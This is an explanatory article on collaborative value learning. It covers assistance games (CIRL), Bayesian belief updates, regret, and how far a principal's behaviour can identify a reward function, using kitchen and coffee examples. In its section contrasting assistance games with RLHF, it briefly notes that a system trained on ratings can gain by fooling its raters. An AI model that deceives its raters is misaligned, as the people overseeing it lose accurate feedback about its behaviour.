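# Collaborative value learning: how agents recover a reward function by questioning each other and acting together

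## What collaborative value learning is and how it is formalised

In collaborative value learning, agents learn a reward function through two-way interaction with one or more agents who already know it. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what someone wants more. The learners question the other agents, watch them, and work with them on a task. In most of the research, the learner is a robot or computer program, and the agent who knows the reward function is a person.

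*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants a household robot to make coffee. The person might explain the steps, and show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a pot under the person's guidance, even if the first attempts are undrinkable.

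The name for this kind of learning comes from *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a Future of Life Institute survey that Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference on beneficial AI. Under the heading "Collaborative Values Learning", Mallah listed three things that agents can do to uncover the reward function of a "target subset" of the group. They can question each other, go through episodes of joint trial and error, and "preemptively disambiguate concepts or events", which means clearing up what a word or situation means before a misunderstanding does damage. In the coffee example, the group has two members and the target subset is the person. Mallah's wording also covers a household whose members want different things, or several machines that help each other work out what one person wants.

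The term "collaborative value learning" never became common, but its methods did, mostly under the names assistance games, active reward learning and preference elicitation. Mallah named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of the 2016 paper, as a leading algorithm, and that line of work is now usually called assistance games. It has spread beyond robotics. For example, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), writing for human–computer interaction researchers, model a user and a software assistant as two agents in a shared task.

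### Decisions, rewards and beliefs

The formal work uses a few terms from the theory of decision-making, and an example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) is enough to explain them. A person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The robot does not know which, and the person cannot tell it directly.

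A *state* describes everything about the world that matters for the next decision. In this kitchen, the state is how many units of each ingredient are ready. Each of the three ingredients can have zero, one or two units ready, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state. Here, an agent can prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after an action. The reward is 1 for completing the right dish and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the average total discounted reward it produces. When the agent can see the whole state, the problem of finding the best policy is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

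The robot in the kitchen cannot see which dish the person has chosen, so its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent receives clues about what is hidden and keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possibilities. Here the unknown is the *reward parameter* θ, which specifies which of the possible reward functions is the person's. It can be as simple as the name of a dish or as elaborate as a set of tests that a finished program has to pass.

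Bayes' rule turns each clue into a new belief. After the robot sees the person take action a, its new belief in each θ is proportional to its old belief times the probability of that action under θ:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ) · b(θ)

Suppose the robot initially considers the two dishes equally likely, and the person is equally likely to start with any ingredient the dish requires. A person who wants a sandwich then starts with bread half the time, and one who wants soup starts with bread a third of the time. If the robot sees the person start with bread, the two products are ½ × ½ = ¼ for the sandwich and ⅓ × ½ = ⅙ for the soup. Dividing each by their sum gives the sandwich a probability of 60%. If the person starts with tomatoes instead, the probability of soup rises to 100%, because the sandwich contains no tomatoes.

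### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function an agent was pursuing from what the agent did, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward function and works out what to do. The inference needs an assumption about how the agent chooses. Most Bayesian versions assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q), as Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Q is the value of taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 the choices are random and give no information about the reward function, and as β grows they get closer to optimal.

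IRL once looked like a direct route to machines that do what people want. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, sketches the naive plan, which was to collect a large record of human behaviour, infer a reward function from it, and train an AI to maximise that function. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found two flaws in the idea of a robot that watches people, infers a reward function and then acts on it.

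If a robot infers a person's reward function from their behaviour and adopts it as its own, it will pursue the person's goals for itself. For example, after observing someone who wants coffee, it will try to get coffee for itself rather than for them. Designers can easily avoid this by fixing the robot's objective as maximising the person's reward, so that observation changes only the robot's estimate of that reward.

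The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL treats the observed behaviour as an efficient way to do the task, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. Someone who is simply making a cup has no reason to open the cupboard with the spare supplies or explain what to do about a scorched pot. The robot also has no way to ask. Malik and his co-authors describe the learner in IRL as a passive observer and the person as an expert who acts as if alone.

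### The hidden-goal model

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already dealt with the coffee problem and the passive robot two years earlier. In its *hidden-goal MDP*, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and all rewards count from the person's point of view. The assistant can start to help before it is sure of the goal, and it can do nothing when help would be premature.

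This model represents the person as a fixed policy, a table of probabilities for each action given the state and the goal. The policy need not be a good one. It does not depend on what the assistant has understood, so the person never acts specifically to make the goal clear.

Fern and his co-authors measured their assistants by *regret*, a term that recurs throughout this literature. Regret is the reward lost by acting on an inferred reward function instead of the true one. If π* is the best policy for the true θ and π̂ is the policy the assistant actually chose on the strength of its inference, then

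regret = V(π*; θ) − V(π̂; θ)

with both policies scored by the true θ. The measure ignores mistakes that make no difference. A robot that has the wrong dish in mind loses nothing on its first slice of bread, because both dishes need one. Fern and his co-authors compared their assistants with an oracle that knows the goal from the start. They found that a short-sighted policy does well in a restricted class of problems, those in which help never hurts and the person always takes up useful help. There its regret is no larger than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal was at the outset. Without those restrictions the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

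### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player in a game. The person, called the *principal*, knows the reward function and the *assistant* does not, and each chooses actions with the other in mind. They called this a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, and it was later renamed an assistance game. The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, sets incentives for an agent, such as an employee, whose own desires may conflict with the principal's. The assistant in a CIRL game has no desires of its own, so any conflict comes entirely from what it does not know.

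The game has the following elements.

| Element | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | The amount of each ingredient that is ready |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the principal (H, for human) and to the assistant (R, for robot) | One unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The amounts rise by whatever the two prepare |
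| Θ | The possible reward parameters; the true θ never changes, and only the principal sees it | Sandwich or soup |
| r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | A single reward function for both players | 1 for the right dish, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The prior, a distribution over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know | An empty counter and, say, an even chance of each dish |
| γ | The discount factor | Say, 0.9 |

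Play begins with a draw from P₀. Suppose it gives an empty counter and soup as the dish, which only the principal sees. In the first round, both look at the counter and choose their actions at the same time. The principal prepares tomatoes, and the assistant prepares bread, which is useful whatever the dish. Each then sees what the other did, and the state becomes one unit of bread and one of tomatoes. The assistant updates its belief, ruling out the sandwich because the principal prepared tomatoes. In the second round, the principal adds more tomatoes and the assistant adds the meat, which completes the soup.

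Both players receive the reward, but in the 2016 definition the assistant's policy depends only on past states and actions, so it cannot use the reward to infer θ. Other versions change the timing. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lets the principal move first in every step, so the assistant can respond to that move immediately.

The shared reward gives the principal a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, though the definition requires neither. Suppose the principal wants soup and the assistant assumes her first move is equally likely to be any of the ingredients she needs. If she were cooking alone, it would not matter whether she began with meat or with tomatoes. With the assistant watching, starting with meat shifts its belief the wrong way, to 60% for the sandwich. The assistant's best action is then to wait a round, because a second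 slice of bread would spoil the soup and tomatoes would spoil the sandwich. The soup therefore takes three rounds instead of two. With γ = 0.9, a dish finished in the second round is worth 0.9 and one finished in the third is worth 0.81, so the principal gains 0.09 by starting with tomatoes. The assistant has an equally direct reason to learn, because its own reward depends on θ and a better estimate of θ lets it do something useful sooner.

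Research on optimal teaching makes the learner's progress the objective, whereas the principal in an assistance game teaches only as far as doing so increases the total reward. She may accept a smaller immediate reward to show the assistant something it can use later. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors used a small example about paperclips and staples to prove that acting as if alone is not always the principal's best strategy.

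### Reducing two players to one

Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to track what the other believes, and what the other believes about their beliefs. Solving the general class, decentralised POMDPs, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which the principal knows.

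The 2016 paper exploits this by introducing an imaginary coordinator, a device from control theory, that sees only what both players see. Before each round, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the principal a table with one action for each possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The principal looks up her own θ and acts. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, because the assistant has no private information and the tables cover every possible value of the principal's. The players do not need a real coordinator, since each can work out the instructions from what they have both seen.

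The game therefore reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the coordinator. Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of the reward parameter, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 27 × 2 = 54 in the kitchen example.

A standard result about POMDPs is that the best policy does not need the full history, because the belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it already contains everything in the history that bears on the decision. The coordinator and the assistant are both uncertain only about θ, so their beliefs coincide. Some optimal pair of policies therefore has a simple form: the assistant's policy depends on the current state and its belief, and the principal's depends on the current state, the assistant's belief and θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) simplifies further by letting the principal's policy depend only on the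 state and θ. This is convenient for computation, but it rules out a principal who stops explaining because the assistant has understood.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the belief update depends on the principal's whole policy as well as on the action she took, which is not the case in an ordinary POMDP. Picking bread raised the probability that she wanted a sandwich to 60% when she was choosing evenly among the ingredients she needed. If her policy is to start with bread for a sandwich and with tomatoes for soup, the same action raises it to 100%, because she would not have started with bread if she had wanted soup.

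The reduction also makes planning computationally demanding, because the coordinator must choose among all |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| possible tables for the principal, each combined with each of the assistant's |Aᴿ| actions. With two dishes and four actions each, there are 4² × 4 = 64 choices per round. With ten dishes there are 4¹⁰ × 4, more than four million. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential growth. During planning, their algorithm already has the assistant's intended response to each possible action by the principal, so it can calculate the principal's best action for each θ directly and skip all the other tables. It then has to search only the assistant's four actions, and the resulting policy is still optimal. Even so, planning over beliefs is generally too slow to do during the interaction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac got exact solutions quickly only for a special class of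 games, in which one action by the principal is enough to reveal the goal.

### What the reduction assumes

Both players have to start from the same prior. If the assistant thinks the principal is unlikely to want soup and she does not know that, she will misjudge how much she needs to explain, and her estimate of the assistant's belief will become less and less accurate.

A stronger assumption is that the two can agree on their policies before the principal learns θ. Without that agreement, they can fail even at a simple task. Suppose the assistant in the kitchen always begins with bread. Under one good convention, the principal begins with bread if she wants a sandwich and meat if she wants soup. Under another, she begins with meat for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. Both conventions finish either dish in two rounds, which is the fastest possible. But if a principal who wants soup follows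 the first convention while the assistant follows the second, she begins with meat, the assistant concludes that she wants a sandwich, and its second slice of bread ruins the soup. Hadfield-Menell therefore distinguishes computing the best pair of policies from solving the game in practice, because nobody can program the person. He also proved that two policies can each be the best reply to the other and still earn less than another pair would.

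*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the advance agreement. The players meet for T rounds, θ may differ from round to round, and each player learns its own policy from experience. Unlike the 2016 assistant, this one sees the reward from each round. Success is measured by *assistance regret*, which compares the reward the players collected with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. With the paper's algorithms, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark as the number of rounds grows. If RP and NP differ, a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, even for a single planner who chooses both policies. The shortfall is therefore due to computational limits rather than poor coordination.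 Learning is faster if the players share a code that maps sequences of the principal's actions to policies for the assistant. Regret against 63% of the benchmark then grows roughly with T^(1/2) instead of T^(3/4).

The model also assumes a lot about people. The principal has to know her own reward function, keep track of what the assistant believes, and plan around it. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, considered these assumptions particularly strong because real people have limited time and attention. The 2018 algorithm loosened one of them. The principal must still know her reward function, but she no longer has to act perfectly, as long as her chance of choosing an action depends in a known way on the action's value, as in the exp(β · Q) rule.

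### The contrast with learning from ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language-model assistants, people rate or compare the system's outputs. A reward function is fitted to their judgements, and the system learns to produce outputs that score highly. The person only provides feedback from outside, whereas in an assistance game the person acts in the same environment as the assistant and pursues the same reward. Laidlaw and colleagues draw two consequences from this difference. First, a system trained with RLHF can gain by fooling its raters, while the assistant in the game gains no reward from fooling the principal because its reward depends on θ itself. Second, RLHF rewards single responses, so the system has little reason to keep track of its uncertainty or ask a clarifying question, while the assistant in the game benefits from asking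 whenever the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. The two approaches overlap, since Carroll showed that learning from comparisons can be written as an assistance game in which the assistant repeatedly asks which of two behaviours the person prefers. Unlike RLHF, the game requires a model of how a person will respond to what the assistant does. If that model is wrong, the assistant will misread the person's actions, which it is supposed to learn from.

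## What the evidence can and cannot reveal about a reward function

Even if an assistant knew exactly what a principal would do in every situation, it might still not know her reward function, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence of a given kind would determine it, except perhaps for differences that do not matter.

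Whether a difference between two reward functions matters depends on what the robot will use them for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the ambiguity that a kind of data leaves with the ambiguity that a task can tolerate. If every reward function that fits the data would have the robot cook the same meal, the robot can use any of them. The ambiguity becomes a problem when these functions match on the situations the robot has seen but differ on one it will face later.

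### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

A reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because under it nothing the person does could be a mistake. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no series of experiments on an optimal agent can rule this function out. Designers therefore have to assume that the person prefers some outcomes to others.

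The units of reward are also undetermined. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every state's reward, leaves the best policy unchanged. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Their result concerns an agent that acts forever. In a task that ends when the dish is ready, an extra reward of 1 per round could make it best for the cook never to finish.

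*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the principal makes a sandwich alone, preparing one unit per round. She finishes in the third round, so her reward of 1 is worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Now let Φ be 0.5 when one slice of bread and nothing else is ready, and 0 in every other state. Starting with bread earns her 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Her next move costs 0.5, which is also 0.45 after discounting because it comes a round later. The bonus and the cost cancel, and the total is still 0.81. R′ looks like the reward function of someone who enjoys getting out the first slice of bread, yet it leads to the same cooking as R.

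The cancellation works for any potential. Whatever the principal does, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which she cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies. Conversely, they proved that any transformation other than shaping and positive linear changes may make the resulting policy worse without further assumptions about the decision process.

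An assistant that sees the principal in only one environment faces further ambiguity. Suppose a button on the coffee machine gives espresso half the time and filter coffee the other half, and pressing it is worth 5 to the principal on average. She may value both drinks at 5, or espresso at 10 and filter coffee at 0, or the reverse. The assistant cannot tell which from her decisions to press the button, because they depend only on the average. If someone then installs a machine that always makes espresso, the assistant cannot tell what pressing its button is worth. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when rewards can depend on the result of an action, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly may give arbitrary values to actions whose results have different probabilities in the new one.

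The table lists their findings for several kinds of data. Each row assumes unlimited data from a principal who behaves exactly as modeled. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

| Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions chosen by the exp(β · Q) rule, with β known | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
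| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with β known | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for events that cannot be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length, with β known | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, plus the scale |

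Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A principal who never makes a mistake shows only which of two trajectories she prefers. If her mistakes become more frequent as the two get closer in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are. This advantage disappears if the assistant is wrong about how mistakes arise.

### Present reward and future benefit

For one common model of behaviour, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit. Their agent receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying its actions. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), so 1/λ plays the role of β. Suppose an observer knows λ, γ, the transition function T and the agent's whole policy π. For any function v of the state, the reward function

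r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes that policy optimal, and v is then the value of being in each state. The observer can choose v freely, so the data leave one unknown number per state.

Counting gives the same answer. With the kitchen's 27 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 27 × 4 = 108 numbers. The policy gives four probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only 27 × 3 = 81 independent numbers, leaving 27 unknowns.

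An action can be attractive for what it brings now or later. Suppose buying coffee gives a commuter a reward of c now and w in the next step, when she is more alert. An observer can infer from her choices only the total advantage of buying it, c + γw. If γ = 0.9 and the total is 1.9, then c and w could both be 1. She could also enjoy the coffee at 1.9 and get nothing from being alert, or barely enjoy it at 0.1 and value alertness at 2. An assistant deciding whether to offer her a caffeine tablet needs to distinguish these cases, because the tablet would give her only the alertness.

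*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to state and action spaces that need not be finite, and finds the same ambiguity: potential shaping, plus arbitrary changes to rewards for events that have zero probability under the observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour can identify rewards up to a constant if they depend only on the state and shaping them with any non-constant potential would make them depend on the action. Whether the second condition holds depends on the transition function.

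Another common response is to add a rule that selects one reward function from the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does this with a normalisation, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions about sparsity and rank. A normalisation makes the answer unique, but the selected reward function may not be the principal's. In the coffee example, a rule that sets w to 0 would always give c = 1.9, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that the tablet is worthless to her.

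### Scale and rationality

Many of these results assume that β is known. If it is not, the assistant cannot separate how much the principal cares from how reliably she chooses. In the logistic model that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use for comparisons, the probability of choosing the better of two options is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the difference in value. A gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 1 with β = 2 both give 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. More comparisons would measure the 88% more precisely, but only the product of β and the gap affects it.

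If β is the same everywhere, this doesn't affect which dish the assistant should cook, because doubling every reward leaves their order unchanged. But it matters when β varies. Suppose the principal chooses dinner attentively, with β = 2, and music while distracted, with β = 1, and the better option is worth 1 more in each case. She picks the better dinner 88% of the time and the better music 73% of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both will infer a gap of 2 for dinner and 1 for music, and will put her dinner ahead of her music when the two conflict. Scale also matters when the assistant weighs her reward against something in other units, such as the burden of an interruption or another person's reward.

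### Setting a scale with lotteries

Questions about lotteries let the assistant place the principal's preferences on a numerical scale. Suppose the principal likes soup best, a sandwich less and no meal least. Because the units are arbitrary, the assistant can set soup to 1 and no meal to 0. The sandwich is then worth some unknown u between 0 and 1. The assistant asks whether she would rather have the sandwich for certain or a lottery that gives soup with probability p and no meal otherwise. The lottery is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so choosing the sandwich means that u is at least p.

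If the assistant always sets p to the midpoint of the remaining interval, each answer halves the interval. For a principal with u = 0.7, the questions go as follows.

| Question | p | Her choice | Remaining interval for u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Sandwich | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Lottery | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Sandwich | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Sandwich | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | Lottery | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

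Five questions leave an interval of width 1/32.

The method assumes that she judges lotteries by their average value and never makes a mistake. Under the logistic rule with β = 2, she would answer the first question correctly only 60% of the time, and the fifth, where the two options are nearly equal in value, only 51% of the time. The assistant would then have to repeat questions and use the frequencies of her answers. With soup fixed at 1 and no meal at 0, it could estimate β from how often she picks soup over no meal, and use that estimate for other questions answered under the same conditions.

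### Watching the principal in different circumstances

Amin and Singh used lotteries of this kind to show how much an experimenter could learn by changing the agent's environment. They distinguish the ambiguity of units, which no experiment can remove, from ambiguity that remains only because the experimenter has not yet seen the agent in a situation that would resolve it. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, might also be rewarding, but less so, and the agent's behaviour in the original maze is the same either way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent now heads for y, then y must be rewarding too.

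Their theorem assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an experimenter who sees the agent's whole policy and can freely choose what each action does. The experimenter first finds the best state with a knockout tournament, pairing the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One experiment tests all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds separately for each state, as in the sandwich example. With 16 states, each tournament takes four experiments, and five more narrow each remaining state's value to an interval of 1/32, for a total of 13. The total grows only logarithmically with the number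 of states.

Real experimenters cannot choose what every action does. In simulations on 10 × 10 mazes, Amin and Singh let the experimenter only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior in two sets of circumstances can be enough to identify a reward function. In their setup, two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition functions. Both follow the exp(Q/λ) rule, and the observer knows λ, both policies and both environments. If the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing", at most one reward function fits both agents, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*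 (2022) explains that this condition fails when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function.

In the coffee example, a second commuter with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 would let the observer find both c and w. If her total advantage from buying coffee is 1.5, then c + 0.9w = 1.9 and c + 0.5w = 1.5. Subtracting gives 0.4w = 0.4, so w = 1 and c = 1. The calculation only works if the two commuters have the same tastes and the observer knows both discount factors. It also amplifies errors. If the observer measures the first commuter's total as 2.0 instead of 1.9, the estimate of w rises from 1 to 1.25.

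In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. Under the same assumptions as Cao and colleagues, two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from their discount factors and transition functions has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations that the experts' behaviour supplies. For the kitchen, the matrix has 108 rows and 54 columns and must have rank 53. Similar tests cover three or more experts, and rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. Such rewards are easier to identify because they have fewer unknowns.

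Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A cook may love sunny days, but she cannot cause them, so nothing she does in the kitchen will show this preference. Not knowing it does no harm until an assistant gains some control over the variable she could not influence.

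For many purposes, an inferred reward function only needs to produce the right behaviour in the next environment. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which data from two experts guarantee this for a third environment, even if the reward itself is not identifiable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another 2022 proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee such transfer. In two-player games, one fixed pair of policies is often not enough to identify the exact reward, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that approximately preserves the second player's best responses.

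### An assistant that changes the principal's situation

In a shared task, the assistant can vary the principal's environment through its own behaviour. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) studied an assistant that announces its policy at the start of each episode, after which the principal plans around it. In their maze game, the two move a cart through a 7 × 7 grid with locked doors between the squares. The assistant can unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step. The principal steers, and only she knows where the three prizes are. Each assistant policy creates a different maze, so the assistant can learn what the principal wants by seeing where she goes in each one.

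According to one theorem, a single policy of the assistant can be enough to identify the reward function up to units. The theorem requires a principal who responds optimally, a reward that depends only on the state, and an assistant that sees the principal's complete policy and can give her actions any effects. It guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but the assistant would already need to know the reward function to find that policy. The assistant can still use the result to test a guess. It plays the policy that would identify the reward function if the guess were right, then checks whether the principal responds as predicted.

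Unlocking doors gives the assistant far less power than that, so Kleine Büning and colleagues also analysed a more modest method. After each episode, the assistant picks a reward function that fits all of the principal's responses so far and plays the best policy for it. Its average regret falls to zero if she responds optimally, she breaks ties at random, and one further condition holds: whenever a wrong reward function leads the assistant to a bad joint plan, at least one of her best responses must count as a mistake under that function. Otherwise, the assistant could keep playing the bad plan without seeing any evidence against it.

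In simulations, an assistant using the method did much better after a few episodes than one that had seen the principal in only one maze. The advantage remained when the principal chose with β = 10 and the assistant saw only her moves and did not know β. Observing her in new mazes was more informative than observing her again in the same one.

### Telling values from irrationality

All of these theorems assume a known link between the principal's reward function and her behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if an observer has to infer that link too. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the policy completely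 and wants to recover the pair.

Any reward function is consistent with an observed policy, because one can always define a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. Someone who makes soup every evening may want soup and know how to get it, or she may hate soup and always choose the worst action by her own standards. Watching her in more environments does not help, because both explanations would fit her behaviour there too.

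Scientists usually deal with such alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found three bad explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
- Each action she takes is worth 1 to her and every other action 0, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
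- Each action she takes is worth −1 to her and every other action 0, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that an observer can't recover a person's reward function by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. An explanation (p, R) pairs a reward function R with a planner p, which turns R into a policy. Some of the simplest pairs are uninformative. In one, she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does; in another, she values nothing and just follows her policy. Each adds only a few lines of code to a description of the policy, while a sensible account of her, with her anchoring errors, forgetfulness and overconfidence, should take much more. Every pair also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that predicts the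 same behaviour, in which the rewards are reversed and the planner minimises them instead of maximising them. Simplicity therefore can't tell the observer whether she likes or dislikes something, such as soup.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the bad ones, and they support this with evidence about the variety of human biases and of people's judgements about rationality. The argument about the reversed twin does not depend on this conjecture.

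Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People often agree when they judge what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. An assistant needs some of these *normative assumptions* too, such as that people usually do better than chance by their own standards. This assumption would rule out the perverse interpretation of the soup-maker, but it would not determine how large her ordinary biases are.

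Asking her does not avoid the problem, because answers are behaviour too. Someone who hated soup and always misreported her tastes would say the same things as someone who loved it and reported them truthfully. But interpreting answers requires an assumption that is easier to defend, since it is more plausible that people answer simple questions sincerely than that they do everything almost optimally.

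*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that some biases make rewards easier to infer if the assistant models them correctly. When the assistant ignored the biases and used the exp(β · Q) rule for everyone, the loss in accuracy was much larger than the differences in accuracy between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid goes to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further off. An assistant that thinks she saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

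### How wrong the model of the principal can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much an error in the model distorts the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging one. Both assume that the assistant picks the reward parameter θ that makes the observed actions most likely, and that the data would identify θ if the human model were right.

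The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. For any dataset and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but for whom the inferred θ is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible between any two parameters. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, and real biases are unlikely to line up with the data so precisely.

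The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by requiring the person and the model to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes her switch back. The average squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's choices and the model's, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate the condition, but small modelling errors did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in their experiments with simulated biases and real people's demonstrations.

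Results that cover all policies are less encouraging. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person can depart from the standard models before inference goes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyzed the size of the error and found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward function. This is consistent with the guarantee from Hong and colleagues, who assume that there is no ambiguity between reward functions and that a smoothness condition holds. A designer who wants that guarantee has to show that both assumptions hold for the principal in question.

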